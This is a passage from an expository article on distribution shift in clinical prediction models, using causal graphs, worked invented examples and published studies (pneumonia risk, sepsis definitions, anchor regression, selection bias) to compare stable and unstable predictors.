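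This criticism applies to the stable distribution too. That distribution gives the risk in intensive care and on an ordinary ward, but the data include nobody who stayed at home, so no distribution learned from them gives the risk of staying at home without a further assumption. The unstable figure is the right one for other purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for patients' care would want the model to predict a low death rate for asthmatics, as long as hospitals keep treating them as before.

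Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by hand, either by deleting its asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for such edits and uses it to set asthmatics' risk to the average. It calls the edit conservative, since their risk may well be above average. With the invented numbers, the edited model would give asthmatics a risk of about 9%, but their true risk under the new policy is 23%. Editing removes the dangerous negative sign from the asthma term, but estimating the correct size of the effect requires other information.

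### Conditioning, intervening and computing counterfactuals

Often no choice of recorded inputs gives a useful stable prediction. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives an example about diagnosing lung cancer. Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. How often they do so varies between hospitals, so E points at aspirin.

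Conditioning on aspirin opens the path E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Conditioning on chest pain opens it too, because pain is a descendant of aspirin. The only stable distribution we can get by conditioning is P(cancer), which gives every patient the same risk. Invariant causal prediction also works by choosing inputs, so it would have the same limitation here.

Intervening does better. The model treats each patient's aspirin use as if someone had assigned it from outside, which deletes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from E. By Bayes' rule,

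P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on the prescribing policy. Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 30% of the others have chest pain; with aspirin, 50% and 10% do. Among patients with chest pain, the chance of cancer is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27) = 23% for those not taking aspirin and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09) = 36% for those taking it. The model still accounts for aspirin's effect on pain, but no longer uses aspirin as a sign of smoking.

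Intervening sometimes removes stable information. If smokers got aspirin equally often everywhere, and hospitals differed only in how often they gave it to patients *because* of their cancer, the arrow from smoking to aspirin would be stable and only the arrow from cancer to aspirin would be changeable. Intervening on aspirin would delete both arrows, but computing whether the patient would take aspirin if they did not have cancer can delete just the changeable one. A patient who would take it anyway is more likely to smoke, which is useful and stable information.

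Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, arrange the three operations in a hierarchy according to how precisely they remove arrows. For the changed example, it looks like this:

| Operation | What it removes | What the prediction can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Aspirin and chest pain | Only how common cancer is |
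| Intervening | Every arrow into aspirin | Chest pain, interpreted in light of aspirin |
| Computing a counterfactual | Only the arrow from cancer to aspirin | Chest pain, and aspirin as a sign of smoking |

Greater precision requires more knowledge. A developer can always learn a conditional distribution from the training data, but hidden common causes can make it impossible to determine an interventional distribution from the same data. For a counterfactual, the developer usually also needs to know the form of the equations that the graph's arrows represent. For example, nobody observes whether a cancer patient would have taken aspirin without the cancer, and in general no experiment can check it.

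In a linear model, the calculation can be a simple subtraction. Suppose a fever drug lowers temperature by half a degree per tablet everywhere, but doctors' prescribing habits vary. A patient with a temperature of 38° after two tablets would have had 39° without them. The model can use that figure, which doesn't depend on how readily the local doctors prescribe the drug.

### Which arrow into a variable changes

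In both versions of the aspirin example, E points at aspirin, so the graph doesn't show which of the arrows into aspirin may change. Intensive care has the same problem. One hospital might stop referring asthmatics automatically, and another might lose half its intensive-care beds. Losing beds affects every patient, while the referral change affects only asthmatics, but we would draw the same arrow, E → intensive care, for both.

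In the papers with Chen, Subbaswamy and Saria therefore mark the changeable arrows themselves. A change in the strength of the arrow X → V is a change in

E[V(x′, W(x)) − V(x)],

where E stands for the average, and W for the other direct causes of V. The expression gives the average difference in V when X changes from x to x′ while the other direct causes keep the values they have when X is x. If the entire mechanism of V may change, one marks every arrow into V.

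The marks don't let us learn anything more about conditional distributions from d-separation. To prove that a distribution is stable when no open path contains a marked arrow, Subbaswamy and colleagues replace each marked arrow with an extra node that points at the same variable, as in an ordinary selection diagram. The marks become useful when someone knows enough to compute counterfactuals and can remove one arrow without removing the others. Even then, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, a mark doesn't show the form of the change. For example, it can't distinguish a change in a variable's average from a change in how strongly an environment variable acts on it.

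An equation for the change can also express such detail. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives one for a laboratory test that doctors order for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The log-odds of a test order are −1 for healthy patients and −1 + 2 for sick ones, and the shift adds δ₀ for everyone and also δ₁ for the sick. With δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0, doctors test 50% of healthy patients and 88% of sick ones, so a test order is still a sign of illness. With δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ = −2, they test 27% of both groups, so a test order no longer indicates illness. The causal graph shows either change as the same arrow, from E to the test order.

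### How large the change is

An arrow from E also doesn't show how large the change is. Under the invented risks in the table, if the hospital sends 85% of asthmatics to intensive care instead of 90%, their risk of death rises from 7% to 8%, and a model that predicts 7% is still close. If the share falls to 10%, the same model underestimates the risk by 16 points. P(death | asthma) is unstable in both cases, and the graph doesn't distinguish between them.

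A developer who insists on a stable predictor gives up useful information to guard against changes that may never happen. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove in their 2019 hierarchy paper that a stable predictor has the same average squared error in every environment. In their simulation, a predictor that used every input had a lower error than the stable one when the changeable arrow stayed near its training strength, but its error grew fast as the arrow's strength moved further away.

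They then drew new environments at random, with strengths centred on the training value of 5. The unrestricted predictor did better on average when the standard deviation of the strengths was below about 3.1, but its worst error was higher at every spread they tried.

They found a similar pattern in 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme. The models used the weather to predict the number of rentals, learning from one season and then predicting the other three. One model used all four weather measurements, while the other used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had picked as a stable set. The table gives the squared errors in predicting the square root of the rental count.

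| | All four measurements | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (range from best to worst) | 105 | 35 |

So the stable model was worse on average, even in seasons it wasn't trained on, but its performance was far more predictable. A rental company would probably prefer the unstable model. The algorithm used some data from every season to select the stable inputs, so these figures may overstate how well the stable model performs.

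In their 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare all three operations on predicting sepsis in 278,947 visits to an emergency department. Doctors order a lactate test more readily when they suspect sepsis, and how readily varies between hospitals. The researchers simulated other hospitals by reweighting the test data to match a hundred different ordering policies. The unrestricted model used every variable, while the conditioning model left out the lactate test. They trained the intervening model on records weighted so that the test orders looked random. They trained the counterfactual model by alternating between finding the ordering policy on which the current model did worst and retraining for that policy.

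When the relation between sepsis and test orders reversed, all three stable models beat the unrestricted one. The counterfactual model had the best worst-case Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and its score hardly varied between policies. But its worst case was only slightly better than the intervening model's, and the intervening model did noticeably better under many of the other policies. On log loss, another common measure, the counterfactual model did worse than the intervening model under every policy.

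Their theory explains why the choice of measure matters. Intervening on a test order amounts to training in an imaginary hospital that decides by coin flip whom to test. The resulting prediction can be perfectly stable without having the lowest worst-case error. Training in a different imaginary hospital can give a lower one, and which hospital is best depends on how we score errors. In a small example with the Brier score, the best hospital sets the variable to 1 in 59% of cases with the condition and 41% of those without it, whereas a coin flip would give 50% for both.

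Lasko and colleagues doubt that hospital models can be both very stable and accurate. Nearly everything in a medical record depends on local practice, and ignoring all of it could reduce accuracy disastrously. Human experts also use such information. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered a scan and why. Butler and colleagues discuss a model that predicts severe dementia. Some clinics prescribe the drug donepezil only at an advanced stage and others at the first signs, so the link between a prescription and the patient's future varies by clinic. They recommend leaving prescriptions out of the model, but would accept keeping them if a stress test showed that accuracy drops only a little when the prescribing policy changes.

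### Limits on the size of a shift

Stating how large a shift to expect can avoid part of this trade-off. A model then has to do well under every change up to that size, and it may use unstable information that remains useful under those changes. In the laboratory example, the user limits δ₀ to between −2 and 2, and the method searches within those limits for the shift that raises the model's error most. The user can also set a separate limit on how differently the change affects sick and healthy patients, so the limits can specify which arrow changes as well as by how much.

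*Anchor regression*, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a linear model to withstand shifts up to a chosen size. It uses a recorded "anchor" variable, such as the season or hospital, that influences the other variables and isn't caused by any of them. The method splits the model's errors into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, then weights the square of the first part by γ. With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A higher γ protects against shifts that are larger than those in the training data but in the same directions. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches a stable one.

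The evidence for this compromise is fairly good. On the bicycle data, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria compared anchor regression with their own intervening method, which relied on a graph they had guessed. Over eight tests on unseen seasons, anchor regression had the lowest error in five (tied in one of them) and the intervening method in three. Anchor regression never did worse than ordinary regression, but it beat it by at most one point, on errors of 20 to 48. The intervening method ranged from about two points better than ordinary regression to seven points worse.

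*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) tests anchor regression on intensive-care data from many hospitals. The method improved predictions most at the hospitals least like the training data. At some of these, the improvement roughly doubled the number of patients that a model trained only on local data would have needed to perform as well.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria object that a bounded method gives no guarantee once a shift exceeds the bound, and that a developer of a safety-critical system rarely knows what bound to choose. This objection is fair when a hospital suddenly changes its admission policy. It is weaker for differences that recur, such as those between seasons or between many hospitals, because past variation gives some idea of what to expect. The rival approach also makes an assumption, that the mechanisms without an arrow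 from E don't change at all.

Knowing the form of a shift can help even when its size is unknown. Butler and colleagues mention recordings of the brain's electrical activity whose reference voltage drifts. The drift adds about the same amount to all nearby signals, so technicians can cancel it, whatever its size, by subtracting the signals' average.

### Heart failure among admitted patients

Asthma can also look protective when it has no effect on treatment. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will need to return to hospital. The model is trained on data from a specialised hospital that admits only serious cases, then used at a community hospital that admits more freely. In the general population, severe asthma and severe heart failure are independent, but both lead to admission.

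Suppose asthma and heart failure each affect 20% of people. Of every 1,000 people, 40 have both, 160 have only asthma, 160 have only heart failure and 640 have neither. The table shows how common heart failure is among admitted patients under three policies, all of which admit everyone who has either condition.

| People with neither condition | Admitted patients without asthma | Admitted patients with asthma | All admitted patients |
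|---|---|---|---|
| None admitted | 160 of 160 (100%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 360 (56%) |
| Half admitted | 160 of 480 (33%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 680 (29%) |
| All admitted | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The strictest hospital admits only patients with asthma or heart failure, so every patient there without asthma has heart failure. A model trained there learns that asthma greatly lowers the risk of heart failure, although asthma makes no difference to that risk at a hospital that admits everyone.

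The graph is asthma → admission ← heart failure, with an arrow from E to admission. In this graph, admission is a collider on every path between E, asthma and heart failure, so the three are independent. That is correct for the general population but wrong for the data, which contain only admitted patients. The drawing therefore needs a special node besides E. Admission becomes a selection node, whose value we fix at "yes" because nobody else enters the data. Conditioning on it opens the collider, and d-separation then gives the right answer: P(heart failure | asthma, admitted) can differ between hospitals. (The S nodes of a selection diagram, despite its name, are not selection nodes.)

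Without the selection node, we would need an arrow between asthma and heart failure to explain the pattern, and arrows from E to both. That graph could reproduce the data from every hospital, but it would imply that one disease protects against the other, and it would represent a single change in admission policy as changes in two diseases.

We also can't remove the instability by recording one more variable, as we could in the pneumonia case. That worked because some pneumonia patients went to intensive care and others didn't, so a model could compare them, whereas every patient in these records was admitted. Leaving asthma out of the model, as Butler and colleagues suggest, would not remove the instability either, because the overall rate of heart failure among admitted patients also changes, as the last column of the table shows. Only the figures for asthmatics are stable, because all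 three hospitals admit every asthmatic. No arrow in the graph expresses this, because it is true of only one value of the asthma variable.

### Reweighting selected patients

Butler and colleagues propose to undo the selection by giving each admitted patient the weight

1 / P(admitted | asthma, heart failure).

At the hospital that admits half of the people with neither condition, we count each of those patients twice and everyone else once. The 320 patients with neither condition then represent all 640 such people, and the rate of heart failure among patients without asthma is 160 in 800, or 20%, as in the general population.

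The method fails at the strictest hospital because the chance of admission for someone with neither condition is zero. The weight would be 1/0, and there is no patient to apply it to. All 160 admitted patients without asthma have heart failure, so the estimated rate of heart failure among people without asthma is 100% whatever weights we use. If the hospital admitted 1% of people with neither condition, the method would work in principle, but about six patients would each have to represent a hundred people, and the estimate would vary widely from one sample to the next.

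Butler and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the weights also requires data on people who were not admitted, which the hospital lacks. They suggest relying instead on outside knowledge that the two conditions are independent. In the example, that would be enough even at the strictest hospital, because it admits all asthmatics. The 20% rate among its asthmatic patients is therefore the rate among all asthmatics and, by independence, among everyone else.

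Even successful reweighting doesn't give the right prediction for every new hospital. It gives 20%, the rate in the general population, but if a hospital admits half of the people with neither condition, a third of its admitted patients without asthma will have heart failure. Predicting for those patients would require multiplying each weight by the new hospital's chance of admitting such a person. The reweighted model is stable only in the sense that its prediction is for a population that no admission policy affects.

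Hospitals select measurements as well as patients, so Lasko and colleagues draw selection nodes for when doctors record data and which variables they record. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect an abnormal result, so tested patients differ from untested ones. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood urea measurement were at lower risk, presumably because they looked healthy. The same data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning "normal". Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), cited by Subbaswamy and colleagues, found that for 68% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted death within three years better than the result did.

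Test orders vary within the data, unlike admission, so weighting could work in the sepsis experiment. Each record got the weight 1/P(order | sepsis, age, sex), where "order" is whether the doctor ordered the test. In their work on evaluating robustness, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the weighted data as data in which orders are approximately random. As with admission, every kind of patient must have some chance of getting the test and some chance of not getting it. Lactate was missing for 89% of the emergency visits. If doctors never order it for some group, such as young patients without sepsis, the weights can't show what those patients' results would have been.

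## An engine, its wheels and the definition of sepsis: when the variables or arrows themselves change

The graphs so far rest on the assumption that all environments share the same variables and the same directions of cause and effect. Mooij and colleagues give an everyday example where the directions differ. The engine drives the wheels when a car goes uphill, but the turning wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill.

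### An arrow that reverses

The uphill graph is engine → wheels and the downhill graph is wheels → engine. Neither has a cycle, but a single graph for both slopes needs both arrows, which form one. The environment node E, which stands for the slope, points at both variables because the engine affects the wheels only uphill and the wheels affect the engine only downhill.

This combined graph is correct but loses information. Suppose we add the accelerator pedal, which affects the engine. Uphill, pedal → engine → wheels is a chain, so the pedal and the wheels are independent once we know the engine's speed. Downhill, the engine is a collider between the pedal and the wheels, so they are independent as long as we don't condition on the engine. The combined graph implies neither independence, because one of the two paths is open whether or not we condition on the engine. It would also look the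 same if the engine and the wheels drove each other on every slope.

An arrow that exists in only one environment is easier to represent. If doctors at one hospital consider age when choosing a treatment and doctors at another don't, we can draw age → treatment ← E. Age is still a parent in the second hospital's mechanism, but it has no effect on treatment there. The graph leaves out only the fact that age and treatment are independent at the second hospital. This is called a context-specific independence because it holds for only one value of E.

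Reversing an arrow may leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Suppose engine speed and wheel speed are each standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 on every slope. Uphill, wheels = 0.8 × engine + noise. Downhill, engine = 0.8 × wheels + noise. Both equations produce the same joint distribution, so there is no distribution shift, and a model that predicts wheel speed from engine speed works equally well on both slopes. But revving the engine speeds up the wheels only when the car is going uphill. This is the opposite of the Los Angeles example, where a shift could make predictions worse without changing a treatment effect.

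A selection diagram can't represent this, because it assumes the two populations share one causal graph. In a footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim relax the assumption a little by letting the analyst start from the target population's graph and add the S nodes as usual, provided that no cycle appears. This works if only the target hospital's doctors consider age, because the diagram then includes the arrow from age to treatment, and an S node at treatment covers the difference. If only the source hospital's doctors consider age, the target's graph lacks the arrow, and an independence we read from it may not hold in the source data.

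Pearl and Bareinboim write that this second case, like a reversed arrow, needs "a more elaborated graphical representation", which they leave for other work. The analyst could handle the missing arrow by using a graph that includes the arrows of both hospitals, but when an arrow is reversed, that graph has a cycle.

### Cyclic models, separate graphs and difference graphs

One response is to accept the cycle, as Joint Causal Inference does. However, a cyclic set of equations may have no solution (x = y + 1 and y = x + 1) or many (x = y and y = x). Mooij and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to "simple" models, in which any subset of the equations has exactly one solution once we fix the other variables and the noise. The engine model qualifies because, on any given slope, one of the two equations does not depend on the other variable.

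Cycles can also make d-separation, the usual rule for reading independences from a graph, give false answers, although it remains valid for some discrete and linear models. The general replacement, σ-separation, implies fewer independences, because knowing a non-collider blocks a path only if that variable points along the path to a variable outside its own cycle. In pedal → engine → wheels, knowing the engine's speed no longer blocks the path, since the engine and the wheels are in the same cycle. Causal discovery also needs a version of faithfulness for σ-separation, which Mooij and colleagues assume without the theorems that support faithfulness in acyclic graphs.

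Another response is to draw a separate graph for each environment, which Mooij and colleagues call the most general approach. Each graph keeps its own independences. But a pair of graphs doesn't show which mechanisms the environments share, so the analyst has to add that information before using data from one to learn about the other. Learning each graph only from its own data also discards the comparison between environments, which was the only evidence of an effect in the aspirin trial. And there is no graph for a new environment, such as a flat road.

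The third response is to draw only what differs. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (Bystrova and Devijver, 2026) studies difference graphs, which have an arrow from X to Y only if the direct effect of X on Y differs between two environments. A missing arrow means the effect is the same in both, possibly zero. In the paper's example, a treatment affects a biomarker and the biomarker affects health, but only the treatment's effect on the biomarker differs between two groups of patients. The difference graph therefore contains only the arrow treatment → biomarker.

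To find such arrows, they compare regression coefficients instead of correlations. Suppose Y = aX + bZ + noise, where X and Z are independent, and only b changes. If a is 1 and X, Z and the noise all have variance 1, raising b from 1 to 2 lowers the correlation between X and Y from 0.58 to 0.41, but the regression coefficient of X stays at 1 because X affects Y exactly as before.

Their algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair's regression coefficient equal in the two environments. Standard discovery algorithms save time by trying only sets of neighbouring variables, but Bystrova and Devijver show that this shortcut can fail here. With 20 variables, their algorithm may have to try 262,144 sets for a single pair. But it doesn't need to learn either full graph, and it can work when two effects cancel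 each other out in one environment.

The method assumes linear effects, no hidden common causes and exactly two environments. It also assumes that both environments share a causal order, so "no edge reversals are allowed". Bystrova and Devijver consider this reasonable in many applications. They expect relaxing it to be hard and leave that to future work. If we applied the method to the car with identical joint distributions, every coefficient would be the same on both slopes, and the algorithm would return an empty graph, meaning that nothing had changed.

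Only the cyclic model, of the three, puts both directions in one graph. Separate graphs seem better when the reversal is known in advance and easy to observe, as on a slope, because they keep the independences that the cyclic graph loses.

### Two definitions of sepsis

The variables themselves can change too. *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions* says that an expert panel in 1991 defined sepsis as systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) due to infection. SIRS is a set of signs such as fever and a fast heart rate. A 2001 conference kept that core in the version known as Sepsis-2. The definition was very broad. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, SIRS was present in 92% of patients with a suspected infection who died within 28 days, but also in 59% of those who survived.

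*Getting a consensus* (Machado, Assunção and colleagues, 2016) summarises the replacement, Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. Doctors diagnose it from a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly six organ systems are failing. The diagnosis no longer requires SIRS.

Butler and colleagues call this a definition-level shift and distinguish it from changes in the patients and in how hospitals measure them. The invented numbers below illustrate the shift for 1,000 patients with infections.

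| | Organ dysfunction | No organ dysfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation | 200 | 400 |
| No inflammation | 50 | 350 |

Under the old definition, 600 patients have sepsis, and under the new one 250 do. A model that predicts the old label perfectly flags all 600, but only 200 of them have sepsis under the new definition. The model misses the other 50 patients who meet the new definition.

We could treat the label as whatever the hospital writes in the "sepsis" column. Inflammation and organ dysfunction then point at the label, and so does E, because the rule for filling in the column has changed. This graph is correct but not much help, because it doesn't show that someone has written down the new rule. If the old records include the SOFA measurements, a developer can apply that rule to the old patients and train on the result. A developer who relied on the graph alone might discard all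 the old records, because E points directly at the label and so no choice of inputs gives a stable prediction.

Alternatively, sepsis under the old definition and sepsis under the new one can be treated as two variables. Every patient has a value for each, whatever the year, and E has no arrow to either. The inequality P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y) then compares the distributions of two different things that share a name. The systematic review *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* supports this view. It compared published models and concluded that the definitions act as different prediction targets and are not interchangeable.

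We can combine the two readings in one graph, old sepsis → recorded label ← new sepsis, with E pointing at the recorded label. E determines which of the two is recorded. The developer has to decide which node the model should predict. Forecasting how many sepsis codes a hospital will report requires the recorded label, but deciding whom to treat requires one of the other two nodes, and the two-variable reading is better for that purpose.

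This depends on having an explicit rule. Butler and colleagues mention the Glasgow coma scale, a partly subjective measure of consciousness, so different examiners may score the same patient differently. If examiners gradually became stricter, nobody could calculate what an earlier examiner would have recorded for today's patients, and we could do little better than draw an arrow from E to the score.

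A single arrow is also enough when the definition is fixed. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* contrasts sepsis with death in hospital, which is typically defined the same way across hospitals, though its frequency varies.

### Measured effects of changing the definition

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model against three definitions of sepsis. They trained a widely used commercial model on Sepsis-3 labels from 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in 2024 without showing doctors the results. Scoring the same predictions for the same patients three times makes sense only if the three definitions are different variables.

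| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1, for reporting hospital quality in the US | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. AUPRC is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over different alert thresholds. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of visits with sepsis.

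The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, which requires both SIRS and organ dysfunction, even though it wasn't trained on that definition. Its AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3, but Sepsis-3 has the most cases, which raises the AUPRC of even random guessing. The model's AUPRC was about 8 times that of random guessing for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. So a new definition can make the same predictions look better or worse, depending on the measure.

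Even a single definition, Sepsis-3, can be interpreted in different ways because it doesn't specify when sepsis begins. Researchers have used the moment the organs deteriorate, the moment doctors suspect an infection, or whichever comes first. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) used intensive-care records to train three kinds of model for each of these onset times. The table gives the AUROC.

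| Sepsis begins when | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs deteriorate | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Doctors suspect infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Either happens | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The choice of sepsis definition changed a model's score by up to 6 points, and the choice of model changed the score by up to 5. The worst model under the easiest definition beat the best model under the hardest, so a reader who compared results across papers could pick the wrong model.

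Much of the difference came from which patients entered the data. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of arriving in intensive care, so definitions that place onset earlier exclude more patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions to every definition, the gap between the easiest and hardest definitions fell from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the neural network and from 4.0 to 2.2 for the boosted trees. A graph of this change therefore needs an arrow from E to a selection node as well as to the label. Because they retrained the models for each definition, the figures measure how hard each target is to predict, not how much the performance of a model already in use would drop if the definition changed.

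A definition can also change when one of its components changes. In October 2025 an updated score, SOFA-2, replaced SOFA, while the Sepsis-3 rule of a two-point rise stayed the same. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both scores to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infections. The two scores gave the same result for 89.6% of the patients. 3.5% had sepsis only under SOFA and 6.8% only under SOFA-2, partly because SOFA-2 adjusts its urine-output limits for body weight.

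The share of patients with sepsis therefore rises from 48.7% to 52.0%, although the patients are the same. An analyst who saw only the labels could mistake this for label shift and correct for a rise in prevalence that never happened. The death rate in intensive care was 6.7% among patients whom neither score identified, 8% to 9% among those whom only one identified, and 15.6% among those whom both identified. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both scores until experts agree on new sepsis criteria.

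The revision could have a larger effect on a model that uses the score as an input. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found that the SOFA and SOFA-2 scores were identical on the first day for only 24.5% of admissions, and that SOFA-2 was lower for 60.2%. The revision may therefore change most of the input's values, even though it changes about one label in ten.

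### New diseases and patients unlike any in training

A reversed arrow doesn't fit into an acyclic graph. Other changes fit easily, but the graph is of little use because the training data lack the cases that matter.

One such change is the arrival of a new class. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. If the label is the actual disease, the arrival of COVID-19 is a label shift, and the graph E → disease → symptom is correct. But recognising the new disease requires an estimate of how often it causes the symptom, which the old data can't provide because they contain no patients who had it.

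The usual repair for label shift can then give a wrong answer with no sign of error. Suppose a symptom occurs in 20% of patients with bacterial pneumonia and 60% of those with flu, and the model includes only these two diseases. One winter, half of all patients have the symptom. If q is the share of patients with flu, solving 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5 gives an estimate of 75%. In fact, 40% have bacterial pneumonia, 20% have flu, and 40% have a new disease that causes the symptom in 75% of cases, which also produces the symptom in half of all patients (8% + 12% + 30%). If more than 60% of patients had shown the symptom, the analyst would have known something was missing, because no mixture of the two known diseases could produce that figure.

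If the label is instead the recorded diagnosis, the graph needs another arrow. While hospitals record the new disease as pneumonia, the patients labelled "pneumonia" are a different mixture than before, so P(symptom | label) also changes. When the new disease gets its own code, the definition of the label changes again, even though the disease is the same.

The same difficulty arises with inputs outside the training support, which is the set of values that occur with positive probability in the training environment. In the Los Angeles trial, the treatment raised the chance of recovery by 0.2 in the young and 0.4 in the old. Suppose that the trial recruited nobody over 80, and that New York's population is 40% young, 40% old but under 80, and 20% over 80. The formula from Pearl and Bareinboim for reweighting by age gives

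0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × u = 0.24 + 0.2u,

where u is the effect in people over 80. The graph still has one arrow from E, to age, and still implies that u is the same in both cities. But nobody has measured u in either. It could be anything from −1 to 1, so the average effect in New York could be anything from 0.04 to 0.44.

To narrow this down, we have to assume how the effect varies with age. If it keeps rising by 0.2 per age group, u is 0.6 and the average is 0.36. If it levels off at 0.4, the average is 0.32. Both assumptions fit the graph and the trial. When a prediction model is applied to an input unlike any in its training data, its output automatically relies on a similar assumption, which depends on the type of model.

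### Variables recorded in only some environments

Environments can also differ in which variables are recorded. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) describes two medical labs. Lab A records lifestyle, a blood test and whether the patient has a disease. Lab B records the same blood test and genetic data, but not the disease. Lab B wants to predict the disease from its own two measurements.

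This can happen without any distribution shift. The patients at both labs may come from the same population, with arrows from lifestyle, blood test and genes to disease. E then has no arrow to any of these variables. To show how the labs differ, we would have to mark on each node which labs record it.

The causal graph can still help if, for each variable, some environment records it together with all its parents. Suppose the graph is smoking → lung damage → breathlessness. One clinic records smoking and lung damage, and another records lung damage and breathlessness. If the clinics share the same mechanisms, we can multiply the factors from each and work out how smoking relates to breathlessness, even though neither clinic records both. That doesn't work for the two labs, because neither records the disease together with all three of its causes.

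Lab B can require its predictions to agree with Lab A's on average. If Lab A finds a 30% risk of disease among people with a certain blood result, and Lab B finds that half of those people carry a gene variant, then the risks for carriers and non-carriers must average 30%. But they could be 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, or 30% for both. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that when the outcome is an unbounded number, there are always predictors that meet this requirement but are as far as you like from the right one.

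They also found that the errors of Lab A's model contain information that the averages leave out. Suppose the outcome is a severity score and a variant carried by 10% of people adds 10 points to it. Lab A doesn't know who carries the variant, so its predictions include the average effect of 1 point. Apart from noise, carriers score 9 points above their predictions and everyone else scores 1 point below. If the variant subtracted 10 points, carriers would score 9 points below and everyone else 1 point above. Lab B knows how common the variant is, so it can work out the size and direction of the effect from the lopsided errors without having seen a case of the disease.

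For this, Guo and colleagues assume that the causes are independent of one another and that the noise is normally distributed and adds to the outcome. They present the method as a proof of concept, not as a robust algorithm for real data. Even under these assumptions, the errors are sometimes not enough. If half of all people carried the variant, half the errors would be 5 points up and half 5 points down whether the variant raised or lowered the score.

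## Census and health data: hidden common causes that differ between environments

In the two-lab example, each lab lacked something the other had recorded, but a variable can also be missing from every environment's records. If that variable influences both the inputs and the label, and its distribution differs between environments, P(Y | X) will usually differ too, even though no mechanism has changed. Causal theory suggests that models that rely on the causes of the label should perform best in new environments, but on real census and health data they did worse than models that used every input. Hidden common causes are one proposed explanation.

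### Causal inputs in 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or dies in hospital. They took 14 of these from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection of tasks that each have their own shift. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are racial groups.

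They sorted each task's inputs with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. An input counts as *causal* if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. For diabetes, these inputs are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. The *arguably causal* inputs include these and any others that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may also influence them. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for instance, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. *Anti-causal* inputs are effects of the label, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

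The causal sets contain only 4 of 25 inputs for diabetes, 4 of 23 for income and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital. The arguably causal sets for the same tasks contain 17, 15 and 1,445 inputs.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, tuned them only on data from the training environments and then tested them in new ones. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input had the best accuracy in both the training and the new environments, within the margin of error. The models that used the arguably causal inputs came next. In seven tasks, the models that used only causal inputs did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

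A less accurate model might still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also compared how far accuracy fell in the new environment. In seven tasks, it fell significantly less for the models that used every input than for the causal models. Accuracy clearly fell less for the causal models only in the task of predicting death in hospital, where they again predicted the more common label.

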